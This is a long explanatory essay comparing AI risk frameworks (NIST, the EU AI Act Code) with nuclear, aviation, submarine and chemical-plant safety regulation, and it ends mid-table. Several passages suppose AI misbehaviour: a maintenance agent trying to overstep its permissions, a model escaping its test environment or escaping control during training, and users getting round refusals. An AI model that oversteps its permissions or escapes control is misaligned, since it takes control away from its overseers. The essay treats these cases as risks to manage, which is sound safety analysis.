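Cyberattacks are on the fixed list. Job losses could come under "economic security" in the open search, but only if the company concludes that they meet the definition of systemic risk. It might decide that they don't, because older models can already do the work of a junior copywriter, and it would then assess them no further.

If the company keeps both risks, it must write scenarios for each. One scenario might describe criminals with little training using the model to find a flaw in a water company's control system and shut off a city's supply. Another might describe businesses that stop hiring junior staff over several years, so that fewer people gain the experience they need for senior jobs. The Code lets the company decide how many scenarios are appropriate and how detailed they should be.

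The analysis has the same five parts for both risks. The company gathers general information, tests the model, works out how the harm could happen, estimates its probability and severity, and monitors the model after release. For the cyberattack, testers can have the model attack a copy of the control system. They must be at least as good at getting results out of the model as the attackers in the scenario would be. The European Commission considers 20 working days a suitable minimum for most tests. Outside evaluators normally have to test the model too.

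The same rules formally apply to job losses, but a test can show only that the model can do a junior employee's tasks. Whether employers will cut jobs depends on wages, demand and what their rivals do. To estimate that risk, the company would have to rely on forecasts, surveys and interviews, all of which the Code allows. The company can express either estimate as a number or in words such as "moderate", so it does not have to put the two risks on the same scale.

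The rules themselves differ at the acceptance stage. Under Measure 4.1, the company must define tiers of risk for cyberattacks. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and they must include at least one that the model has not yet reached. The company must also describe the safeguards that each tier would require and forecast when its models will exceed the highest tier they have reached so far. Developers use the same "if-then" arrangement in their own frameworks.

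For risks to jobs, the company may use other criteria if tiers would not be suitable. It still has to justify them, but it does not need a measurable limit, safeguards agreed in advance or a forecast. It could decide, for example, that the risk is acceptable as long as it publishes research on employment and consults trade unions. Those steps might be worthwhile, but a regulator would find it hard to show that the company had exceeded an acceptable level of risk.

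The Code requires the company to judge whether each systemic risk is acceptable and whether all of them together are. Several risks can each be acceptable while their total is not. If a model carried ten independent risks, each with a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster would be 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%. A company with a limit of 1% for each risk would still accept every one of them. The Code requires the company to explain how it judges the total, but gives no method for adding the risk of a cyberattack to the risk of job losses.

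Both judgements need a safety margin to allow for weak tests, future improvements in the model and safeguards that fail. If any single risk or the total risk is unacceptable, the company may not go ahead until it has fixed the problem. It may have to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models itself and order a company to restrict or recall one. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to meet the duties for models that were on the market before August 2025.

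### Action or paperwork

A company can thoroughly document a long list of risks without changing its product to reduce them. Under the NIST framework, it could record that a risk cannot be measured, decide that the remaining uncertainty is within its tolerance and release the product. Under the EU Code, it could call a societal risk "moderate" and accept it by a standard it wrote itself.

NIST acknowledges part of this problem, warning that using the framework will not by itself give an organisation the accountability or incentives it needs, and that trying to eliminate every risk can waste scarce resources. A team that writes a paragraph on each of fifty harms has less time to test for the worst ones. NIST recommends giving the highest risks the most attention, which makes a broad framework more like a narrow one.

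The paperwork can still be useful if someone outside the company reads it. Before putting a model on the EU market, a signatory must send regulators a report that explains why it considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. The company then has a written reason to reconsider if those conditions arise. Signatories must also search for unfamiliar risks, using open-ended tests that look for unexpected behaviour as well as tests for known dangers. This duty fills a gap, since Stelling and colleagues found that most developers had made almost no commitment to search for such risks.

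How carefully regulators read the reports will depend on their staffing. In July 2025, the experts who led the drafting supported a proposal to expand the Commission's AI safety unit to 100 people and the whole team responsible for the Act to 200. They said the existing staff were exceptional but too few, and had so many urgent deadlines that nobody was assigned to follow developments in frontier AI.

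Societal harms are also harder to handle through this process because most of the safeguards that the European Commission gives as examples change the model or control access to it, such as cleaning training data, blocking dangerous requests, or releasing the model first to vetted users. These measures could make a cyberattack much harder, but they would do little for someone whose employer has replaced them with a model that is working as intended. A company can follow every step of the process for such a risk and still have few useful safeguards to choose from. Reporting rules are also better suited to sudden events. A company has to report serious incidents, such as serious harm to a person's health, but a gradual decline in hiring produces no incident to report.

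### Looking beyond the model

Some legal and technology scholars think the deeper problem is that these frameworks focus on the technical system. In their view, harm comes from how a model, its users and the institutions around them interact, so making each component safer may not make people safer. They compare this with the flooding of New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. The government responded to the broken levees with a $14.5 billion flood control system, but weak public services and crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the nearly 1,400 deaths.

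These critics object to only some of the NIST framework, which covers organisations and the setting in which people use AI. They complain partly that practice has become narrower than the text, since NIST's later work, like that of the UK's AI Security Institute, has concentrated on testing models and on technical safeguards. The critics would start with a harm, such as the sexual abuse of people through fake images, and trace everything that contributes to it. Depending on what they found, the best response might be to clean a model's training data, change how a platform handles complaints or train the people who deal with victims.

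The critics also doubt that companies should run the process largely by themselves. A developer has an interest in finding its product safe and may know little about schools, hospitals or domestic abuse. They would prefer that the businesses using AI assess each use, with help from outside experts and the people affected, but would not expect those businesses to assess risks to society as a whole.

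Defenders of work on the model reply that a change to the model affects many uses at once. If a developer prevents its model from giving instructions for making a nerve agent, it does not have to rely on thousands of customers to do the same. Developers also have expertise and access that few governments can match. Under the EU Code, they are already expected to consider the software around the model, the amount of human oversight and the vulnerability of the people or systems it could affect, as well as the model itself. Suggested sources of evidence include interviews with the public and consultations with communities.

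The defenders have the better case on dangerous knowledge that a few developers control, while the critics have the better case on harms that depend mainly on the setting in which a model is used. The Code's provisions for outside views are also weaker than they first appear, because community consultation is one of several methods a company can choose from. A company could meet the requirement to gather general information with web searches and a literature review, without speaking to anyone the model might harm.

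## The case for copying nuclear and aviation safety

Under the NIST framework, and for many risks under the EU Code, a company decides how much risk is acceptable. In nuclear power, a government agency decides how safe a reactor must be, and the operator has to show that its plant meets that standard before it gets a licence. Some researchers think AI developers should be regulated in a similar way and adopt the engineering methods that go with it.

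Researchers at SaferAI, which scored twelve developers' frameworks, have worked out this view in the most detail. Behrens and Özcan reached a similar view in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* by comparing AI with nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines. They found that in those industries government agencies commonly set the acceptable level of risk and inspectors check that companies keep to it, while AI developers mostly govern themselves. Self-governance is more limited in the EU now that the Commission can enforce duties under the AI Act.

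Supporters argue that AI developers face a problem these industries have already dealt with. A meltdown does too much damage for engineers to learn by trial and error, so they had to find ways of judging a design before it failed. Behrens and Özcan add that strict rules often came only after a disaster. For example, the United States introduced safety guidelines for federally owned dams in 1978, after several had failed. AI developers could avoid waiting for a disaster by borrowing rules that already exist. Engineers developed most of these rules to deal with accidents, though, and nuclear regulators cover sabotage and terrorism under separate security principles.

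### Surviving a fixed list of accidents

In the 1950s, nobody could calculate how likely a reactor accident was, so US regulators made pessimistic assumptions about certain hypothetical accidents and relied on defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which now licenses reactors, published a history of its policy in 2025, titled *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. According to this history, the early regulators never directly addressed how safe was safe enough.

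Their method, deterministic analysis, is still the basis of reactor licensing. Regulators list severe but credible events, called design basis accidents, and the operator must show that the plant can withstand each one. A standard example is a sudden break in the reactor's cooling system. Engineers assume that the break has happened, that the worst single failure of a safety system happens at the same time, and that the operators may be slow to respond. They then work out whether the emergency cooling would keep the fuel below a set temperature. If it would not, the design has to change, however unlikely the break is.

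This method needs no statistics on how often pipes break, and its pessimistic assumptions leave a margin for what the engineers do not know. But it tests only the accidents on a list, so a plant can pass every test and still fail in a way that nobody thought of. In 1979, a combination of equipment failures and human errors damaged the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues note in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) that deterministic analysis had struggled to predict this kind of accident.

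### Counting the paths to a meltdown

The US Reactor Safety Study had already used a method better suited to such combinations, probabilistic risk assessment, in 1975. It was the first study to apply the method systematically to nuclear power. Its analysts mapped the chains of events that could lead to a serious accident and estimated how often each would occur. The method spread through the industry after Three Mile Island.

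The basic tool is the event tree, which starts with one fault and branches each time a safeguard works or fails. Suppose a reactor loses its outside power supply on average once every 100 years. It needs electricity to keep its core cool, and it has two backup generators, each of which fails one time in 100 when needed.

| First backup | Second backup | Calculation | Frequency per year | Result |
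|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Not needed | 0.01 × 0.99 | 0.0099 (once in about 100 years) | Core stays cool |
| Fails | Works | 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.99 | 0.000099 (once in about 10,000 years) | Core stays cool |
| Fails | Fails | 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 | 0.000001 (once in a million years) | Core damage |

With two fairly ordinary generators, a fault expected once in 100 years leads to an accident expected only once in a million years. Multiplying the probabilities in this way is valid only if the generators fail independently, which they would not if one flood could disable both.

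The figure of one failure in 100 comes from a second tool, the fault tree, which works backwards from a failure to its causes. A generator might fail because its starter battery is flat (0.5% of the time), its fuel line is blocked (0.3%) or a crew has taken it apart for maintenance (0.2%). Any one of these would stop the generator, so the analyst adds the probabilities and gets about 1%. The estimates come from plant records, component tests and expert judgement.

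The tree also shows where to spend money. If the operator gave each generator a second, independent starter battery, both of a generator's batteries would be flat at the same time only 0.0025% of the time. Each generator would then fail about half as often, and the frequency of core damage in this example would fall by about three-quarters.

A full assessment covers thousands of such sequences. Even sequences that each occur once in a million years matter in combination, because 100 of them add up to core damage once in 10,000 years.

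Analysts divide the work into three levels. At Level 1, they estimate how often the core is damaged. At Level 2, they estimate how often the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor, then fails and lets radioactive material escape. At Level 3, they estimate the harm to people and the environment outside the plant. If the containment failed in one of every ten core-damage accidents, the sequence in the table would cause a release once in ten million years. If a particular neighbour had a 1% chance of dying in such a release, their risk from the sequence would be one in a billion a year. The uncertainty grows at each level, since the number of deaths depends on factors such as the weather and how quickly people leave.

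Deterministic analysts are deliberately pessimistic, but probabilistic analysts try to be realistic, because an operator who exaggerated some risks more than others could spend money on reducing the wrong ones.

### What the nuclear limits measure

A probability is useful to regulators only if they have something to compare it with. In 1986, the NRC adopted two numerical health objectives. Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden accidental death that people living within a mile of a plant already face. For people within ten miles, the plant's operation should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of dying from cancer. Guidance for newer types of reactor converts these objectives into yearly limits of 5 in 10 million for early death and 2 in a million for cancer death.

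Checking a plant directly against these objectives would require a Level 3 assessment, so the NRC uses simpler proxies for operating plants. *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (NRC, 2018) gives a guideline of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year for core damage and 1 in 100,000 for a large early release, meaning one that happens before people nearby can evacuate effectively.

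Behrens and Özcan give a different figure, writing that US operators must keep the risk of a large release below one in a million a year. The NRC proposed that number in its 1986 policy as a general guideline for its staff to examine. The staff never produced a workable definition of "large release". In 1993, they concluded that any definition, combined with the one-in-a-million figure, would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives, and the NRC commissioners let them stop working on one. The NRC still uses the large-release measure when it reviews new designs, but it switches to large early release by the time a plant first loads its fuel.

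The NRC calls even the current figures "indicative values only" and uses them mainly when an operator asks to change the terms of its licence. Suppose a plant has an estimated core damage frequency of 5 in 100,000 a year, and its operator wants to test a pump less often. The NRC would consider the change if it added 2 in a million, but normally not if it added 2 in 100,000, even though the new total of 7 in 100,000 would still be within the guideline. The operator must also preserve defence in depth and safety margins, whatever the calculated risk.

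The US objectives cover deaths but not contaminated land. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety supported exploring changes to how the rules treat economic damage, but the commissioners chose only to update their guidance on costs and benefits.

In setting limits, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) starts instead from one person's yearly risk of death from activities on a nuclear site. The figures below come from the two US documents and ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014, revised 2020).

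| Country | What the figure measures | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Core damage, per reactor per year | 1 in 10,000 |
| United States | Large early release, per reactor per year | 1 in 100,000 |
| United Kingdom | Yearly risk of death for a worker, above which it is unacceptable | 1 in 1,000 |
| United Kingdom | Yearly risk of death for a member of the public, above which it is unacceptable | 1 in 10,000 |
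| United Kingdom | Yearly risk of death for either, below which it is broadly acceptable | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The US guideline for core damage and the British limit on risk to the public are both 1 in 10,000 a year, but the first is the chance that a reactor's core is damaged and the second is the chance that a neighbour dies. With the chances assumed earlier (the containment fails one time in ten, and the neighbour then dies one time in 100), a reactor at the US guideline would expose that neighbour to a risk of 1 in 10 million a year, a thousandth of the British limit. Anyone who applies a number from these industries to AI therefore has to keep the unit it was set in.

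ONR also has targets for radiation doses, the frequency of accidents and the effect of a major accident on society. It based the last of these on earlier advice that an accident causing a hundred to several hundred deaths should happen no more than once in 100,000 years.

### As low as reasonably practicable

A British operator that meets the limits still has to keep reducing the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The duty comes from the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which uses the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable". The regulator, ONR, treats the two phrases as interchangeable when it assesses a plant, according to its draft of a new edition of *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026).

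Under ALARP, an operator may refuse a further safety measure only if its cost would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Suppose an extra pump would cost £2 million and prevent harm worth £1 million over the life of a plant. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it. Under ALARP, the operator might well have to install it, but could refuse a pump that cost £100 million. The higher the risk, the greater the disproportion ONR expects before an operator may refuse.

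When a risk is below one in a million, inspectors need not ask for more improvements, because their time is better spent on larger risks. But the operator is still legally required to make any improvement that is reasonably practicable. EDF Energy's *Review of PSA Results* compares the calculated risks of the UK EPR reactor design with the British targets, as one part of the argument that those risks are as low as reasonably practicable.

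ONR tells its inspectors to avoid arguments over small changes to a calculation, because moving an estimate from just above a target to just below it does not make an unsafe plant safe. Where a plant only just meets a target, inspectors should take a pessimistic view of the estimate.

### Aircraft and the organisations that run them

The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely occur less than once in a billion flight-hours. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) converts this to one event in 114,155 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. A fleet of 10,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 33 years to fly a billion hours. Manufacturers can't demonstrate such a rate with test flights, so they have to calculate it from the reliability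 of the parts, much as nuclear analysts do for generators.

Aircraft makers must also pass deterministic tests. For example, an aircraft must still be able to climb safely if an engine fails at the most critical point of take-off. This rule applies even if the manufacturer can show that its engines almost never fail.

Between the late 1990s and the 2010s, regulators concluded that good design rules were not enough, because some accidents arose from the way people, procedures and technology interacted in aircraft that met every design standard. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, responded by promoting safety management systems, which organisations use to look for hazards before they cause an accident. ICAO published its first manual on these systems in 2006. They became an international requirement in 2013, when Annex 19 to ICAO's founding convention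 took effect.

An airline might receive several reports from pilots who nearly turned onto the wrong runway at the same airport. Its safety staff would rate the likelihood and severity of a collision on a grid, brief crews on the layout or ask the airport for clearer signs, and then check whether the reports became rarer. This process depends on pilots admitting their mistakes, so the industry tries to maintain a "just culture", in which people can report problems without fear of retaliation.

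### Certification without probabilities

The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme aims to ensure that a nuclear submarine's hull stays watertight and that the vessel can recover from flooding. Touzet and colleagues report that the programme does not use probabilistic assessments for certification, because nobody can verify them.

SUBSAFE requires "objective quality evidence", meaning statements of fact based on observations, measurements or tests that someone else can check. For a hull, this includes records of where the steel came from and proof that the structure withstood a given pressure. The Navy will not certify work without this evidence, however well the shipyard did it. The programme also keeps design, control of materials, and construction and testing separate, so each can be checked independently.

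Navy engineers still draw event trees and fault trees to find out how a submarine could be lost, but they do not multiply probabilities along the branches. Instead, they have to show that the vessel can withstand each scenario. Analysts have estimated the probability of failures in new technology with no historical evidence, such as fires in lithium-ion batteries, but only to help improve the design.

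Because of this programme, people who distrust numerical estimates of AI risk can still accept the example of high-hazard industries. Under the Navy's standard, a developer could rely on a record, checked by someone outside the team, that the test computers had no connection to the internet, but not on an estimate that a model had a 1% chance of escaping from its test environment.

### A risk limit for AI

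Campos and colleagues follow the nuclear and aviation model of setting a limit first and working back from it. Their framework differs from most developers' frameworks mainly in starting with a risk threshold, which Campos and colleagues call a risk tolerance. Developers usually start with a capability threshold and leave the acceptable level of risk unstated. The framework also has the usual steps of identifying, analysing and treating risks, and a separate part on who in the company is responsible. SaferAI later scored developers against criteria adapted from the framework.

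Ideally the tolerance combines a probability with an amount of harm, such as a 1% chance per year of a given sum in damage. If nobody can quantify the harm, a company can describe a scenario and limit its probability. The framework's example is at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the tolerance through a democratic process. Until they do, developers should publish their own tolerances and justify any departure from the norms of other industries.

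A developer cannot measure the yearly probability of disaster directly with tests, so it converts the risk tolerance into two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator tracks the danger, usually through a score for what the model can do. A key control indicator tracks how well the safeguards work. Each risk indicator is paired with a control indicator, so that a certain score requires a certain standard of safeguards, as in the developers' if-then commitments.

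Campos and colleagues give a fictional example of a risk indicator paired with a control indicator. The risk indicator is a score of 60% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, and the control indicator is "security level 3" on a scale of how hard a model is to steal. A model that reaches the score needs that level of security to keep the chance of economic damage on the scale of $500 million below 1% a year.

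This example uses invented numbers. Suppose experts judge that criminals who stole a model with a score of 60% would have a 20% chance of causing that much damage within a year. To keep the overall chance below 1%, the developer must keep the chance of theft below 5%, since 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01. If security level 3 achieves this, it becomes the required standard. Now suppose the next model scores 80%, and the experts put the criminals' chance of success at 50%. The chance of theft must then fall below 2%. With the old security, the overall risk would be 2.5%, so the developer must improve its security or stop.

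Any two of the tolerance, the score and the standard of protection therefore determine the third. Campos and colleagues point out that developers have few safeguards against the gravest risks, so in practice they can often adjust only the model's capability. If the safeguards can't reach the required standard, development has to pause.

Even if nobody steals the model, paying customers could misuse it, so the developer would need a second control indicator, such as the number of times a month that users get round the model's refusals. The developer should also watch for changes outside the company, such as criminals making more use of language models.

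The method also works for accidents, such as an outage caused by the maintenance agent that might exploit a flaw to get past a missing password. Suppose the tolerance is one serious outage a year across all customers, who give the agent 10 million tasks a year. If the agent tries to overstep its permissions in 1 task out of 10,000, that makes 1,000 attempts a year. Assuming that every attempt the safeguards miss causes an outage, they can miss no more than 1 in 1,000. If customers double their use of the agent, the safeguards can miss only 1 in 2,000, although the model hasn't changed. A limit per task, like aviation's limit per flight-hour, would let the number of outages grow with use.

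Much of the risk management work can happen before the final training run. Developers can often forecast a model's abilities from its size and training data, and prepare safeguards in advance, when there is less commercial pressure to cut corners. An aircraft maker can wait until the first flight to have its safeguards in place, but an AI developer can't wait until release, because a model might escape control during training.

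Campos and colleagues also copy the way other industries divide responsibility. A named manager owns each risk and makes decisions about it. A chief risk officer challenges those decisions but does not make them, a committee of the board oversees both, and internal auditors report to the board. SaferAI found that most developers' frameworks lack internal audit, which this structure would add.

The framework is more lenient in one respect than the nuclear practice it draws on, because it lets developers add new abilities until risk reaches the tolerance. A British nuclear operator must keep reducing risk below the limit unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, a duty known as ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable). The NRC also does not let a plant make large changes that would raise its risk all the way to the guideline. An AI regulator could close this gap by adding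 an ALARP duty to the tolerance.

Linking a test score to a probability of damage is harder. Campos and colleagues would ask experts which tasks a model must be able to do before it would raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company by, say, ten percentage points, but they concede that such links remain difficult to establish. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) warn that estimates for rare or new catastrophes may produce a very broad range instead of a clear line, and they recommend thresholds with a margin of safety. If the experts in the example had put the criminals' chance of success anywhere between 5% and 50%, the permitted chance of theft would range from 20% down to 2%, and a cautious developer would have to plan for 2%.

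### What five industries have in common

A framework built on probabilities leaves out the deterministic methods that reactor and aircraft engineers also use. Touzet and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the Campos framework, compared five sectors and found that all of them combine deterministic and probabilistic methods.

| Sector | Deterministic methods | Probabilistic methods |
|---|---|---|
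| Nuclear power | Withstand each design basis accident | Estimate core damage, release and harm to the public |
| Aviation | Climb safely after an engine failure at take-off | Rate hazards by likelihood and severity |
| Cybersecurity | Score software flaws by severity, largely ignoring the chance of attack | Estimate the expected yearly loss in money |
| Finance | Survive a fixed scenario, such as a severe recession | Estimate the loss that a bank will exceed on only 5% of days |
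| US Navy submarines | Certify only on evidence that others can verify | Estimate the risks of some new technologies |

The mix of probabilistic and deterministic methods varies widely between sectors. Banks rely mainly on probabilities, with stress tests as a backstop, while the submarine programme does almost the reverse. The word "deterministic" also has very different meanings across sectors. A reactor that passes its test can withstand a broken pipe, but a severity score for a software flaw provides no guarantee about the system that contains it. The finding is therefore firmer for nuclear power and aviation than for cybersecurity. The comparison also doesn't show how much these methods contributed to any sector's safety record. Touzet and colleagues call risk modelling only part of the explanation.

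They conclude that AI needs both kinds of method, with deterministic guarantees for harms so severe that their probability "must be zero". Deterministic analysis doesn't provide that guarantee in nuclear power, where a reactor that has passed every required test still has some chance of melting down. A more modest version of the proposal would require developers to show that their safeguards work in a fixed set of severe scenarios, regardless of how likely those scenarios are thought to be.

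Even that would be difficult with current models. Developers do not design a model's behaviour part by part, so they can't list all the ways the model might fail, and it may get around a rule that looked secure. Touzet and colleagues therefore want more research into AI systems that engineers could prove safe.

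## How high-hazard industries divide accidents, sabotage and harm to the public

The limits and fault trees that AI researchers want to borrow from nuclear power deal with accidents. But terrorists may also attack reactors or hijack aircraft, and both industries affect people who never chose the risk, such as those who live under a flight path. Comparisons with AI often skip how the industries handle these other harms. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology and sorts them by subject: the technology's early years, rivalry between states, international agreements and domestic safety regulation. It does not treat the division between accidents and attacks as a separate subject.

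High-hazard industries may keep separate rules for each kind of risk and add a duty to coordinate, instead of summing the risks. Nuclear power comes closest to doing this.

### Safety, security and safeguards

Nuclear regulators use three similar words for three different problems.

| Regime | What it guards against | Who might cause the harm | Main international treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Accidents that release radiation | Nobody on purpose | Convention on Nuclear Safety (1994) |
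| Security | Theft and sabotage | Terrorists, thieves and disloyal staff | Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material (1980) |
| Safeguards | Diversion of material to weapons | The country's own government | Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) |

Safety and security staff need different habits for sharing information. Safety engineers publish their mistakes and the details of problems such as a faulty valve so that other plants can learn from them. Security staff do not disclose their plans or weaknesses such as a gap in the fence, because an attacker could use them.

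Safeguards inspectors have another problem, since they may suspect the government that licenses the plant. The International Atomic Energy Agency therefore sends its own inspectors, who compare a country's records with the material they find. The agency treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. Its inspectors aim to notice if that much goes missing, without having to estimate how likely the government is to cheat.

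### A fixed attacker instead of a probability

The NRC's 1986 safety goals, the source of its numerical accident limits, leave out sabotage and diversion because, according to the 1986 policy, there was "no basis on which to provide a measure of risk". The NRC confirmed in a later paper that the goals apply only to reactor accidents. They also exclude safeguards, routine operation, worker protection and the environment.

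In the earlier example of a reactor with two backup generators, chance failures would disable the outside power supply and both generators at the same time about once in a million years. A saboteur who understood the plant would cut the power line and wreck both generators on the same night, so the operator could not use that figure to estimate the danger of an attack. Past attacks are too rare to estimate a frequency from, and attackers also respond to defences, for example by trying another gate if the operator strengthens one.

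Since 1979, the NRC has instead used design basis threats, which describe the attackers a plant must be able to defeat. The current federal regulation, *Purpose and scope* in the eCFR, describes saboteurs who are well trained, are willing to kill or be killed, and know which equipment to destroy. They may have an insider who opens doors, disables alarms or joins the assault. They carry silenced automatic weapons and explosives, and may come in several groups by land and water. Plants must also prepare for vehicle bombs, cyberattacks and a threat from their own staff.

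The NRC has a second design basis threat for the theft or diversion of material suitable for a bomb. Neither threat's description includes a probability, and the public text doesn't give the number of attackers. The design basis threat is the security counterpart of the design basis accident.

To plan for the threat, an operator identifies its "target sets", the combinations of equipment that an attacker would have to disable to release radiation. In the example, the power line and the two generators form one target set. A fault tree can reveal the same combination, but the security planner leaves out the probabilities and asks whether the attackers could reach all three before the guards stopped them. NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposal to revise the rules, reports that a plant currently needs at least ten armed responders and that its guards practise against mock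 attackers.

A plant's defences can fail if the regulator assumes too weak an attacker. In the 1990s, according to Nuclear Engineering International, the threat the NRC assumed was three attackers and one insider who could supply information but not take part. Officials assumed that the intelligence agencies would detect a larger conspiracy and that terrorists did not want to die. The NRC added a vehicle bomb after the 1993 attack on the World Trade Center but was otherwise slow to revise its assumptions. The attacks of 11 September 2001 involved nearly 20 suicidal attackers in four groups.

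The NRC later strengthened its description of the attacker but still left out attack from the air, as World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations* reported. The NRC regarded defence against hijacked airliners as a job for the armed forces and other agencies. A design basis threat therefore also divides responsibility, because the operator must defeat the attacker described and the government must deal with anything stronger. An AI developer's threat model usually leaves out who is responsible for stronger attackers. For example, it may describe the criminals the safeguards should stop without naming anyone to deal with a hostile state.

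### Aviation's separate annexes

ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, sets standards in annexes to its founding convention. Annex 19 covers safety management, Annex 17 covers hijacking, bombs and other deliberate interference, and Annex 16 covers environmental harm. Annex 16 sets limits for noise, engine emissions and carbon dioxide, each in its own unit. ICAO has no method for offsetting worse performance in one area, such as noise, with better performance in another, such as security.

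Some equipment doesn't fit this division. The cockpit door protects the pilots from hijackers, but it also determines who can reach the controls in a medical emergency. ICAO put its requirement for strengthened doors in Annex 6, which covers aircraft operation, and applied it to larger passenger aircraft from November 2003.

### The cockpit door

Before 2001, a determined passenger could break into most cockpits. After the September 11 hijackers did so, regulators required cockpit doors that could withstand bullets and forced entry. The BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, described how the door lock worked on one Airbus A320.

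A crew member who wanted to enter the cockpit typed a code on a keypad, which sounded a buzzer inside. A pilot could then look at a camera image and unlock the door. If nobody answered, the crew member could type an emergency code, which provided a way in if the pilots were unconscious. The buzzer then sounded for 15 seconds, and if the pilots still did not respond, the door unlocked for five seconds.

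A pilot could override the emergency code by moving a switch to LOCK, which disabled the keypad for five minutes, and could repeat this as often as necessary. The override protected the cockpit from a hijacker who had forced a crew member to reveal the code, but it relied on the person inside being trustworthy.

On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings flight 9525 left the cockpit while the aircraft was cruising at 38,000 feet. Twenty-nine seconds later, the co-pilot set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet, according to BEA's *D-AIPX Final Report Presentation* (2016). The entry buzzer sounded about four minutes after the captain left. Someone then knocked for three and a half minutes, and the cockpit recorder later picked up violent blows on the door. The aircraft hit a mountain in the French Alps less than eleven minutes after the captain left. All 144 passengers and six crew died.

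The US design basis threat for reactors includes disloyal insiders. The cockpit lock had no equivalent protection against insiders, although there had been a warning. According to FlightGlobal, an apparently similar event had destroyed a LAM Mozambique Airlines aircraft sixteen months earlier, in 2013.

Some airlines already required a cabin crew member to enter the cockpit whenever a pilot left it. Euronews (2015) reported that Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings, had no such rule. Three days after the crash, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recommended that all airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit.

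The BEA did not support changing the door, because it judged attacks from the cabin to be a greater threat than another crash like this one. It argued that "a door cannot address a risk that could be present from both sides". *Germanwings crash BEA calls for less medical secrecy for pilots* (Euronews, March 2016) reported that the investigators had not recommended a compulsory second person in the cockpit either. They concentrated on pilots' health. The co-pilot had suffered from depression during training and later flew under a special medical waiver. He had borrowed about €41,000 for his training, and his insurance would have made a single payment of €58,799 if he had become permanently unfit to fly. The BEA wanted more help for pilots who feared losing their licence if they admitted a problem.

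EASA surveyed the industry (EASA, *Summary of survey results SIB 2015-04*, 2016) and weakened its recommendation in July 2016. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that the new advice let airlines decide for themselves after assessing the risks.

Almost ten years later, EASA restored the two-person recommendation in *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (18 May 2026), mainly because a pilot who is alone may fall ill. It cited Germanwings, a Lufthansa incident in 2024, and research which found that strengthened doors can create safety risks of their own. Experience in countries that require a second person, including the United States, China and Japan, had also shown no new danger large enough to outweigh the benefit.

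However, bringing a second person into the cockpit means that the cockpit door opens more often and the cabin loses a crew member who might be needed in a fire. EASA therefore advises airlines to keep the door open as briefly as possible and not to use the most senior cabin crew. The two-person recommendation still isn't compulsory, and a national authority can accept another arrangement if the airline shows that it is equally safe.

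The lock kept its basic design throughout these changes. Although the two dangers fall under separate annexes, both agencies had to weigh the danger of hijackers against that of a pilot alone behind a locked door. They did so by judgement, without adding up probabilities.

### Chemical plants and their neighbours

The European Union's rules for chemical plants involve the public more directly. They are named after Seveso, an Italian town where a chemical plant released a cloud of toxic dioxin in 1976. The first Seveso directive followed in 1982, and the current one, Seveso III, dates from 2012.

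The duties increase with the quantity of dangerous substances on a site. Every operator covered by the directive must have a policy for preventing major accidents. Sites with larger quantities also need a detailed safety report and an emergency plan, and local authorities must plan for the effects outside the site. If a fire at one plant could set off an explosion at the next, their operators must exchange information.

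In 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in the crowded districts around it. The rules have covered land-use planning since 1996. Governments must keep suitable distances between dangerous sites and places such as homes, public buildings and parks. They must consider this when a company wants to build or alter a plant, and also when a developer wants to build houses near an existing one, because new housing can increase the danger to the public even if the plant doesn't change.

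Neighbours receive information about what the plant does, what could go wrong and how to respond. They can comment before the authorities decide on a new site, a major change to a plant or a new development nearby. But a detailed inventory could help a saboteur, so authorities may withhold parts of it. The directive deals mainly with accidents and leaves most protection against deliberate attack to other laws.

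Some countries judge the danger to a whole neighbourhood using a frequency-fatality curve, or F-N curve, which shows how often accidents at a site would kill N or more people. Analysts list the possible accidents, estimate the frequency and death toll of each, and add up the frequencies from the deadliest accident downwards. The site in this table is invented.

| Accident | Deaths | Times per million years | Times per million years with at least this many deaths | Dutch guideline |
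|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic gas cloud | 100 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Explosion | 10 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| Fire | 2 | 100 | 106 | None below 10 deaths |

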